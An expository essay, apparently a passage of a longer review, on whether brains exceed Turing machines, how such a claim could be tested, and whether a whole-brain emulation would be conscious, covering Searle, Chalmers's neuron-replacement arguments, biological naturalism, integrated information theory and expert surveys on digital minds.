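Scientists seldom expect certainty from an experiment. In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover accepted a weaker standard when he devised a procedure for judging, from repeated noisy measurements, whether an average is a rational number (a fraction). No finite set of measurements can prove this, because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Cover's procedure gives a verdict after each measurement and can reverse it later. It eventually settles on the right verdict, except for a negligible set of irrational averages, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

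Leshem, in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, applied this standard to a box that supposedly prints the digits of a particular uncomputable number, such as one whose digits list which programs halt. A successful test would eventually accept the right box for good and eventually reject every other box for good. Leshem proved that no program can carry out such a test, because anyone who had the program could use it to compute the number:

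1. Beyond some length, the test accepts every opening stretch of the true number.
2. If an opening stretch contains a wrong digit, the test accepts only finitely many ways of continuing it. Otherwise some endless false sequence would keep winning acceptance.
3. To find the seventh digit, list all the strings of a certain length that the test accepts. Repeat this for longer and longer strings until all those on the list have the same seventh digit. That digit is correct.

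The same conclusion follows from Kelly and Schulte's results for observations with finitely many outcomes.

An experiment could refute the claim that a physical process produces an uncomputable number, although Leshem concludes that none could. If a box is supposed to show which programs halt, a single program that halted after the box had shown "never halts" would refute the claim. The theorem only rules out a test that gives the right verdict on every possible box. It also applies only if the testers follow a program, which someone who thinks brains can do more than Turing machines might deny.

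Some questions about uncomputable sets meet Cover's standard. Suppose we number all programs and want to know whether the average of some noisy measurements is the number of a program that halts. If the average seems to be 7, we answer no until program 7 halts, and yes from then on. Leshem proved that a procedure like this almost certainly settles on the right answer. But it tests a fact about one number, and a brain that solved the halting problem would have to be right about every program.

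### Checking answers we could not find

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Leitsch and colleagues give an example with two networks of dots joined by lines. Suppose the box outputs that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. To check this, we repeatedly pick one of the networks in secret, shuffle its labels, and enter the result into the box, which must output which one we picked. If the networks are the same, the box can do no better than chance, and the probability that it is right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

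Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Such proofs seem to let us verify answers to problems much harder than those whose solutions are quick to check directly. This counts against a speculation in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* that we might not be able to verify answers to such harder problems.

In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved that interactive proofs can be used even for the halting problem. In these proofs, a tester questions two devices that cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles, whose measured states are correlated. If a program halts, the devices' answers can quickly convince the tester that it does, however long the program would take to run. If it never halts, their answers will probably fail to convince the tester. Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes use a result of this kind in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence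 Based on The Halting Problem* to argue that a whole could plausibly have properties that nobody could derive from its parts.

The test would expose a wrong "halts", which running the program cannot do. But passing the test would not show that the devices did anything uncomputable, because for any program that halts, ordinary computers could find this out by running it and then use the particles to give convincing answers.

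Leitsch and colleagues also suggest testing a box on questions for which people already have proofs. If it always answered correctly and took no longer when the proofs were harder, it would behave unlike a program that searches for proofs. They accept that this would not verify the box. A program with the answers stored in a table would behave the same way, so the testers would also have to keep their questions secret.

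### Ordinary computers cannot pass either

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, points out that finite tests cannot fully verify an ordinary computer either. A calculator might get a billion multiplications right and the next one wrong. The calculator's results so far would also be consistent with a hypercomputer that had run out of memory. Ord similarly argues that we could have as much reason to trust a source of uncomputable digits as to trust that a real computer works like an ideal one.

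This is a good reply to anyone who rejects super-Turing machines only because finite tests cannot verify them. We trust a calculator on numbers nobody has tried because we know how its circuits work, and we might trust a halting box in a similar way if we had a well-tested theory of it. But we would have to rely on that theory much more heavily, because we can check any multiplication by hand but have no method that would check every answer about halting.

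Chow illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for a contradiction in a very strong set of mathematical axioms. Suppose we ask the box whether the program will halt, and the answer is no. This is evidence that the axioms are consistent if we already trust the box, or weak evidence that the box works if we already trust the axioms. If we trust neither, it is hard to see what we have learned.

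### Why randomness is not evidence

The many random events in a brain do not make it super-Turing in any useful sense, even though almost all endless random sequences are ones that no Turing machine could print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a random process has no independent rule linking its outputs to its inputs. Nobody can set it to answer a chosen question, and a second run gives different results.

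Tossing a fair coin does not let a program compute any new functions, because the program can work through the possible tosses instead. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that the same is true of a biased coin, as long as a program can calculate the bias. Ord and Kieu explain in *Using biased coins as oracles* that a program can replace the coin by keeping a running total of the probability of each answer.

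For example, suppose a coin lands heads a third of the time, and a program tosses it twice and answers "yes" unless both tosses are heads. Two tails have a probability of 4/9, and a head followed by a tail has a probability of 2/9. Both outcomes lead to "yes", and their combined probability is 6/9, which is more than half, so an ordinary program can answer "yes" without tossing anything.

Ord and Kieu prove that a coin with a suitable uncomputable bias would let a computer calculate any function of whole numbers with as small a chance of error as we like. But measuring the bias takes so many tosses that a synapse, used as the coin, could supply only about 17 binary digits of the bias in a lifetime.

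Ord and Kieu show that a series of coins whose biases vary at random around an uncomputable average works as well as a coin with a fixed uncomputable bias. So fluctuations in a synapse's probability of release do not rule this mechanism out.

The average would have to be a useful number, though. Ord and Kieu conclude that a bias picked at random would almost certainly extend a Turing machine's power, but this is true only in a weak sense. The logician Gerald Sacks proved in the 1960s that the chance that a randomly chosen sequence would help with a particular uncomputable problem, such as the halting problem, is zero. A synapse that happened to have an uncomputable bias would therefore help no more than a fair coin with such a problem, unless something had tuned the bias to the right value.

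### Six conditions for a usable computation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions that a physical process must meet before people can use it to compute something. A brain meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | How a brain compares |
|---|---|
| Observers can read the inputs and outputs without error | True of written questions and yes-or-no answers, but not of exact voltages or concentrations |
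| A rule that does not depend on the process links outputs to inputs | True of "Does this program halt?", but not of "whatever this brain does next" |
| Users can repeat the process and get the same result | Only roughly, because the brain changes and the person may remember the question |
| Users can choose the input | True of a question put to someone, but not of spontaneous activity |
| The system is physically constructible | Brains exist, but a supposed uncomputable component might not |
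| The system does not break down before it finishes | True of short tasks, but people get tired, make mistakes and eventually die |

Much of what people cite as beyond computers does not count as evidence, because no independent rule determines the correct output. For example, no rule specifies the one correct poem for each occasion, so writing even a brilliant poem does not give the values of an uncomputable function.

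Repetition and breakdown are less serious problems. Experimenters could disguise a question or put it to many people. No laptop can run forever either, but we know enough about laptops to predict what one would do with more time and memory. We would need similar knowledge of the brain to claim that it could go on solving an uncomputable problem if it had more time.

These conditions apply to the modest physical thesis, which covers only processes that someone can use to compute. A brain might depend on an uncomputable process that no observer could use. But step 2 of the argument for substrate independence requires a program to reproduce only the brain's functions. Such a process would therefore threaten step 2 only if replacing it with a computable or random one would affect those functions, and experimenters could look for that difference.

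### What a convincing case would need

A good case that a brain exceeds Turing machines would have five parts:

1. an uncomputable task that someone has specified without reference to the brain
2. reliable performance on that task that rival programs cannot match
3. a physical theory that explains where the uncomputable quantity comes from
4. a mechanism that can use this quantity despite the brain's noise
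5. an experiment in which disabling the mechanism removes the ability

The task could be to decide whether a given set of square tile designs can cover an endless floor. Each tile has coloured edges, and neighbouring edges must match. Each design can be used any number of times, but tiles can't be rotated. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no program can answer this question for every set of designs. Experimenters could give people new sets, with more and more designs, and see whether they kept answering correctly without slowing down.

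People could outperform every existing program without doing anything uncomputable. The best human players beat every program at Go until 2016, although Go is computable, since a program with enough time could work through every possible game. The result of an experiment would count as evidence only if programmers had seriously tried to match the people in it and failed. Even then, the people might be using a method that a computer could run but nobody had yet written down.

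That is why the case also needs a theory. Nayebi finds that proposed hypercomputers either have infinities built in or rely on an "oracle" whose workings nobody explains. Siegelmann's infinitely precise weights are an example of the first. Penrose's proposal is closer to the second, because it depends on a future theory of quantum gravity.

Ord discusses the shift function, an uncomputable quantity that would not have to be infinitely precise. It gives the greatest number of steps that any machine with *n* states can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. If we knew a number at least that large, we could run any such machine for that many steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. So if a quantity in nature grew at least as fast as the shift function, we could use it to solve the halting problem.

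Such a quantity soon becomes too large for a brain to contain as the number of states grows. For machines with two symbols and five states, the value is 47,176,870. For six states, it is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, in which each ten is raised to the power of everything above it. The number of molecules in a brain has only 26 digits.

A mechanism that relied on precision instead would have to get around the limits set by the theorems about noise, perhaps by storing its information in many separate parts. Finally, the experiment would have to disable the mechanism selectively. If a drug made people worse at the tile puzzle but also made them drowsy, the result would be weak evidence about computability. The result would be more convincing if they could still do other puzzles of similar difficulty, and if their special ability returned when the drug wore off.

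### Modulators, glia and microtubules

None of the chemical or quantum processes discussed so far comes close to meeting these requirements:

| Requirement | Modulators | Glia | Microtubules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable task | None proposed | None proposed | Recognising mathematical truth, according to Penrose |
| Performance beyond programs | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Theory of an uncomputable quantity | None; the known chemistry is computable or random | None, for the same reason | A proposal that awaits a theory of quantum gravity |
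| Mechanism that survives noise | Yes, for ordinary signals | Yes, for ordinary signals | Disputed |
| Selective experiment | Removing modulators changes or stops a stomach rhythm | Blocking a glial signal makes fish give up less | A drug delays the effect of an anaesthetic in rats |

The strongest evidence on modulators and glia comes from experiments in which blocking particular signals changed particular behaviours. The case for microtubules is weakest on this kind of evidence. Experimenters would test a super-Turing mechanism the same way, but the behaviours in these experiments are computable. For instance, a program can count failed attempts to swim and then stop trying.

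The microtubule proposal at least includes a task and the beginnings of a theory. But Penrose's only reason for thinking the task uncomputable is the argument from Gödel's theorem, and the anaesthetic experiments did not test that argument.

Failed simulations are not good evidence either, because a model may have left out an ordinary process, as the worm's wiring diagram left out peptides.

### What would count against it

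No finite set of observations can prove that brains never exceed Turing machines, for the same reason that none can prove that they do. But some evidence would make it less likely that they do, for example if an emulation matched a brain on new tasks and continued to match it under drugs, fatigue and injury, or if measurements showed that a supposedly uncomputable quantity carries only a few bits before noise obscures the rest.

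A more direct test would be to replace the suspected component with a digital device, as the dynamic clamp replaces a transmitter's electrical effect on a crab neuron. If the animal or person kept the ability, then the ability would not depend on anything uncomputable in that component. Nobody can yet do this for the microtubules in a living neuron.

Work on the shift function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives some evidence of how people do on an uncomputable task. Finding its value for five-state machines took until 2024 and required an online collaboration to determine which of about 181 million machines halt. Its members wrote programs that settled nearly all of them, proved the few remaining cases separately, and had a computer check the whole result. They also found a six-state machine they could not settle, because its behaviour depended on a problem in number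 theory that known methods could not solve.

The mathematicians made progress by finding proofs and writing programs, and got stuck where they had neither. This is what we would expect if their brains were computable, but it does not refute Penrose, who never claimed that mathematicians can settle such questions quickly.

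## Whether reproducing the brain's functions would be enough for a mind

Suppose that everything brains do is computable, and that somebody builds an emulation that performs every function of one person's brain. According to step 4 of the argument for substrate independence, a mind depends only on the brain's functions, so the emulation would have a mind. We could not test this by watching the emulation, because even people who reject step 4 expect it to complain of headaches just as the person did.

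### Intelligence, understanding and experience

"Mind" can mean intelligence, understanding or conscious experience, and step 4 is easier to defend for some of these than for others. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, so anything that reproduces these functions of the brain is intelligent by definition.

A creature has conscious experience if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that creature. Feeling a scraped knee and tasting chocolate are examples. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but can't solve many problems, so experience doesn't seem to need much intelligence. Intelligence may also be possible without experience. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, grants that current AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways, but treats their consciousness as a separate question.

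Understanding is harder to classify. If understanding a sentence means being able to explain it, draw conclusions from it and act on it, the emulation understands whatever the person did. If it also requires a conscious sense of grasping the meaning, the emulation understands only if it is conscious. So most of the disagreement about step 4 is about experience.

### Searle's room and the simulated storm

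John Searle gave the best-known argument against step 4 in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to assemble answers that a native speaker would find convincing, but still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the person lacks, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

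Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person in it doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He argued that the person would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In his version, the person opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. He thought that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

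These examples rely on our intuition that such systems couldn't have minds, and that intuition is unreliable. The person in the Chinese room acts as the processor, which is only one part of the system, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that a hundred billion neurons do produce consciousness, even though that seems just as odd.

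Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and that simulated digestion doesn't digest a real pizza. But a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, as the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* notes. Rain has to act on a particular substance, while a sum comes out the same in any material. Choosing a chess move or remembering an address seems to be like doing a sum. The dispute is over whether pain is more like a sum or more like rain, so neither comparison can settle it.

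### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers tries to address this question without relying on intuitions about strange systems. He holds that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, have the same experiences. A description of functional organisation lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It leaves out what the parts are made of.

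Zenon Pylyshyn and others had already imagined replacing neurons with chips. Chalmers turned the idea into an argument:

1. Suppose a silicon system could have exactly the same organisation as you but no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of systems between you and it, with one more neuron replaced by a chip each time.
3. Each chip does what its neuron did, so everyone in the series says and does the same things.
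4. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes in one step or fades gradually.
5. If it vanishes in one step, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, someone in the middle has only faint experiences but sincerely describes them as vivid. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees a tepid pink and insists that the uniforms are bright red.
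7. Joe is awake, rational and paying attention, and such people are not that wrong about their own experience.
8. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

Searle had imagined a case in which, as chips replace your neurons, you want to cry out that you are going blind but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that your new belief that you are going blind would need a basis in the brain. The remaining neurons work as they always did, and the chips do what the replaced neurons did, so nothing in the brain's functioning has changed that could account for the belief. This is a good reply unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

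The seventh step is weaker. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they can't. Chalmers says these people no longer reason normally, whereas Joe does. But every rational person we have met has had a brain made of neurons, and someone who thinks experience depends on neurons has no reason to expect a half-silicon person to be equally reliable. Chalmers accepts that the argument shows only what is plausible.

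Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, questions whether vanishing and fading are the only options. Perhaps consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does, and depends on brain activity as a whole, so it doesn't dim piece by piece. Then the series might include people who are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, but nobody who definitely has faint experiences and misreports them.

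Chalmers considers a second argument more powerful. Suppose the silicon system does have experiences, but sees blue where you see red. Between you and it is a series of versions of you that are 10% silicon, 20% silicon and so on. Ten steps too small to notice can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Now suppose you have a silicon copy of the tenth of the brain replaced in that step, installed as a backup, and a switch that changes between the original and the copy. Each time someone flips the switch, your experience of an apple in front of you changes from red to blue or back. Yet you notice nothing, because your organisation hasn't changed and every thought goes on as before.

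It is hard to believe that anyone could miss such a change. Chalmers adds that if we could, our experiences might already be changing without our noticing, since the molecules in our brains change constantly. But doing the experiment wouldn't settle the question, because its design guarantees that you would report no change whether or not the colour you experienced had changed.

### Must the replacement parts handle real molecules?

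Both arguments depend on replacement parts that do everything relevant the originals did, and much of what neurons do is chemical. Chalmers gives each chip small devices that detect electrical and chemical signals, convert them into digital form, and convert the chip's output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary wire can connect the chips, so chemistry is needed only where silicon meets living tissue. If glia do more than support neurons, he says, we should replace the glia too.

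A chip among living neurons would have to release real transmitter. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, imagines neurons miles apart, with a device at each end of the connection that stores the right molecules. When one neuron releases some transmitter, a signal triggers the device at the other end to release the same amount.

The chip's transmitter stores would need refilling. Suppose a neuron has 7,000 outgoing synapses and fires once a second, and each synapse releases a packet of 2,000 glutamate molecules 30% of the time. The neuron would then release about 4 million molecules a second. At that rate, a solid block of glutamate the size of its cell body, about 20 micrometres across, would run out in about two months. The chip would therefore have to recycle its transmitter, as living tissue does. It would also need to respond to dopamine, adenosine and dozens of other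 molecules, and change its responses with experience, all on time.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that only something very like a neuron could do all this. Brains evolved without separating information processing from staying alive. ATP, for example, is both a cell's fuel and a signal to its neighbours. In Campero and colleagues' summary of the argument, a replacement would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary from place to place and depend on its history, and keep modifying itself. Cao accepts that other materials might reproduce narrow abilities, but doubts that they could reproduce everything a brain does at once.

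If Cao is right, the replacement argument can't rely on its series of half-silicon people. Chalmers anticipated this and replied that his principle would still be true, because it covers only what would follow if two systems had the same organisation and doesn't require that silicon can have it. Cao agrees that the two positions are compatible, and Mogensen notes that the principle leaves open whether only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the right organisation.

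The principle would then be safe but not very useful. Cao disputes step 3, the claim that something other than living tissue could do the brain's jobs, but not step 4. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar contrasts Cao, for whom biology matters because of what it does, with the philosopher Ned Block, for whom it could contribute to consciousness in a way that has nothing to do with the brain's functions. Block notes that the only systems we are sure are conscious turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and writes that "we would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant".

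### Replacing larger pieces

The argument doesn't require the parts to be single neurons. If a chip the size of a neuron can't hold the necessary equipment, we could replace a larger region. The replacement would have to exchange molecules only with the tissue around it, and a program could calculate the chemistry inside.

Larger regions have less surface relative to their volume. In a cube of tissue 1 millimetre wide, about half the volume lies within a tenth of a millimetre of the surface. In a cube 1 centimetre wide, only about 6% does. These figures somewhat understate the interface needed, because long axons connect the middle of a region to distant parts of the brain, and modulators arrive from elsewhere. Each of those connections would also need a chemical interface.

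But bigger pieces weaken the argument about Joe. If one step replaces a third of the brain, it is less strange for experience to disappear in that step. Bigger pieces do less damage to the argument about the switch, because it allows for replacing up to a tenth of the brain, or about 17 billion cells in a human, which leaves plenty of room for equipment.

Cao could object that the new region doesn't have the same organisation, because its parts no longer make ATP or clear away waste. That is true if the organisation is described in fine enough detail, but Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine how the person would behave in any situation, and a region could match the original at that level without making ATP. Someone who thinks the missing details still matter to experience has to accept that flipping the switch could change what you feel without your noticing.

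The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a modulator that changes how a pain feels without changing any synaptic discharge. If you could tell anyone about the change, it would affect the neurons that control your speech and so alter some discharges, and a good emulation would have to include the modulator's effect. If you could never report or even notice the change, it is hard to see what reason anyone would have to think it had happened. So the replacement argument makes it implausible, though not impossible, that chemistry affects experience without affecting the brain's functions.

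### Why consciousness might need life

Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on living processes. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls Seth's case for this view probably the most developed, but raises many objections to it.

Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A brain's most basic job is to keep its body alive, by predicting and controlling things like heart rate, temperature and blood chemistry. On this view, moods and emotions are how that control feels from the inside, and other experiences build on them. The work of staying alive extends down to the reactions by which each cell replaces its own parts. A computer's program can be moved to another machine, but Seth sees no level of the brain at which one could separate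 a program from the living material that runs it.

This explains why an emulation might be missing something. It could calculate every reaction in a cell's metabolism, but those calculations wouldn't repair the computer or keep its power on. Simulating metabolism is in this respect like simulating rain, which makes nothing wet, and unlike simulating addition, which produces a real sum. Thagard argued only that real minds need energy. Seth adds that the system must use energy to keep itself in existence.

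The view is weakest where it connects staying alive to feeling anything. Bacteria also maintain themselves, and few people think they are conscious. Seth relies on the theory that brains work mainly by prediction. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks this is "probably a wrong turn", though he welcomes the rest of the view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

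Godfrey-Smith has his own reasons for thinking biology matters. In a 2016 paper he connected minds to metabolism, which takes place among molecules that water constantly knocks about. Living things control this disorder without eliminating it, whereas engineers design computers so that it makes no difference. He also stresses that brains have rhythms and electric fields involving huge numbers of cells at once, including the analog waves that Earl Miller studies. A program can represent such a pattern as a list of numbers, but the computer running it doesn't contain the pattern the way a brain does.

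In 2025 Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a compromise called biological computationalism. They accept that consciousness is a kind of computation but think digital computers do the wrong kind. They argue that biological computation mixes separate events, such as spikes, with continuous changes, such as those in voltage, that its large and small scales constantly affect each other, and that the need to save energy shapes all of it.

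If the scales can't be separated, whole-brain emulation may not be feasible, but that is a practical objection. Milinkovic and Aru can show that an accurate emulation would lack consciousness only if the physical process itself matters, and not just its results. Their view is then another objection to step 4, and the argument about the switch applies to it too.

None of these researchers says that only natural brains can be conscious. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on AI's current path, but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

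### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory also implies that the right program isn't enough, but for reasons unrelated to life. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. The theory's measure of consciousness, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of a system's power to affect itself would be lost if we cut the system in two at its weakest point. If none would be lost, Φ is zero and the system as a whole isn't conscious.

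A small device shows how two systems can do the same job but differ in Φ. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe one with two parts, *x* and *y*, that can each be 0 or 1. At every step *x* takes the old value of *y*. Meanwhile *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the input and the old *x* was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The output is *x*. A single input of 1 makes the device alternate forever:

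| Step | Input | *x* (output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We could build a different device with a new pair of parts for every step, each used once. Signals in it would only ever move forward. It would give the same outputs for as long as its parts lasted, but its Φ would be zero, as it is for any system without loops. The original device has a loop, so its Φ can be above zero. (Nobody needs to think that a two-part device has much of a mind.)

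According to the theory, an emulation on an ordinary computer has a similar problem. The program may describe billions of neurons that all affect each other, but the computer's circuits are not connected that way. Campero and colleagues explain that Φ stays low even when measured at the level of the program, because the simulated parts affect each other only through components such as the processor. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues worked through an example in which a simple computer perfectly simulates another system without sharing its pattern of causes and effects. The theory therefore conflicts with computational functionalism, but it does not require living cells, because it allows that a chip with physical parts connected like neurons could be conscious, whatever it was made of.

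The difference also matters for Chalmers's argument. He extends it from chips to a single worker who does each part's job in turn and keeps written records, which is close to how a processor runs a program. Someone who accepts replacing neurons with chips could still reject this extension, because merging the parts changes what physically affects what.

Critics object that no ordinary experiment could test the theory's conclusions. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a system without loops can reproduce all the behaviour of one with loops, including its reports of experience. Supporters reply that they can test the theory on human brains, for example during sleep and anaesthesia, and then apply it to machines. That is reasonable, but the human evidence would have to favour the theory over rivals that imply something different about computers. Step 4 has the same problem,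 because its supporters can't confirm it by asking an emulation how it feels.

### What does the material do?

Kanai and Ma offer the most detailed recent defence of simulated consciousness. They think the slogan that a simulation is never the real thing runs together four relations:

| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer reads one system's states as standing for another's | A weather program's numbers stand for air pressure |
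| Implementation | Some way of matching the states works for all relevant inputs, not just one recorded run | An observer's elaborate code that keeps tracking a calculation |
| Intrinsic realisation | The matched states also make a real difference inside the system | The two-part device built from two memory cells |
| Duplication | The physical make-up is also the same | A second living brain |

They argue that consciousness requires intrinsic realisation, and that the other relations are either too weak or unnecessarily strong. A film of a brain wouldn't be conscious, because changing one frame has no effect on the next. A lookup table would also fail, because although it could give the same outputs as the two-part device, no part of it does the job of *y*, so nobody could hold *y* at 0 and see what followed. An emulation could realise the brain's organisation even if it was a simulation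 to the people who built it.

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the same consciousness. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It still shows that calling a system a simulation isn't enough to rule out consciousness, and that a critic has to name what the system lacks. Kanai and Ma ask what causal role neurons, glia or metabolism would play, if they are essential, that another material couldn't.

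Biological naturalists can answer by naming an effect on how the brain processes signals, as Cao does. An emulation would then need to include that effect, and the only issue is whether it can. They can instead name physical self-maintenance, which an ordinary emulation lacks, but they still have to explain why it produces experience. Block can reject the question, because on his view the chemistry might matter without playing any special functional role.

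The question is therefore a good challenge to Seth and a weaker one to Block. It also applies to the view that organisation produces experience, because nobody has explained why it should, and Kanai and Ma say that their framework doesn't try to. The main advantage of step 4 is that anyone who rejects it has to accept that people could be badly and permanently wrong about what they feel.

Even if Kanai and Ma are right, an emulation on an ordinary computer might not qualify as a mind. They leave open whether a stored program has states of the right kind. Supporters of integrated information theory say it doesn't, because they treat the hardware components as the basic units and allow a system to be conscious at only one level of detail. Kanai and Ma reply that the real units might be combinations of components, and that more than one level might be conscious at once. Neither side has evidence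 that settles the question.

### Which objections rule out digital minds?

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections by how much each would rule out if it were correct:

| What the objection implies | Objections |
|---|---|
| Digital consciousness is impossible | Arguments from Gödel's theorem; chaos; the need for analog processing; integrated information theory; slicing problems; electromagnetic fields |
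| Digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles | Too much computation; doubts about whether programs represent anything by themselves; biological complexity |
| Computational functionalism is wrong or incomplete, but digital consciousness may be possible | Computer architecture; physical time; the role of unused machinery; self-production in living things; quantum properties |

The classification ranks claims by how strong they are, not by how good the evidence for them is. Campero and colleagues place the biological views of Godfrey-Smith, Seth, Aru and Cao in the middle row because these researchers mostly doubt that digital minds are likely without declaring them impossible. Biological computationalism, which came later, would belong in the top row if continuous physical processes are essential, and in the middle row if they are only hard to copy.

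Two less familiar objections apply directly to emulations. Slicing problems arise if someone splits every wire and component of a computer lengthwise, so that one machine gradually becomes two running the same program. It is hard to say when one experience becomes two, or whether there could be one and a half. The other objection is about physical time. Someone could pause an emulation in the middle of an experience and restart it a thousand years later, and it is unclear what would happen to the experience. Both are real puzzles for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for a mind. But slicing would be almost as puzzling for a brain if someone could divide every neuron the same way, so it may show that we don't know how to count experiences rather than that computers have none.

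Johnjoe McFadden argues that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field, and that because the field is a single thing, it could explain why experience is unified. A program can calculate the field's effects on neurons without producing the field. If McFadden is right, an emulation that ran such a program would do everything the brain did without being conscious.

### What experts expect

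Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. The median answers were:

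| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone or something will create one eventually | 73% |
| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |

The difference between 90% and 73% reflects practical doubts, such as whether a catastrophe might come first or people might decide not to build such systems. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters.

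Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part. The 90% figure isn't independent support for step 4, because participants based their answers on the arguments already described, including gradual replacement. A larger survey, which Caviola helped run, covered members of the American public and a more representative group of AI researchers. The median person in each group gave 2050 as the year by which AI systems are as likely as not to have subjective experience.
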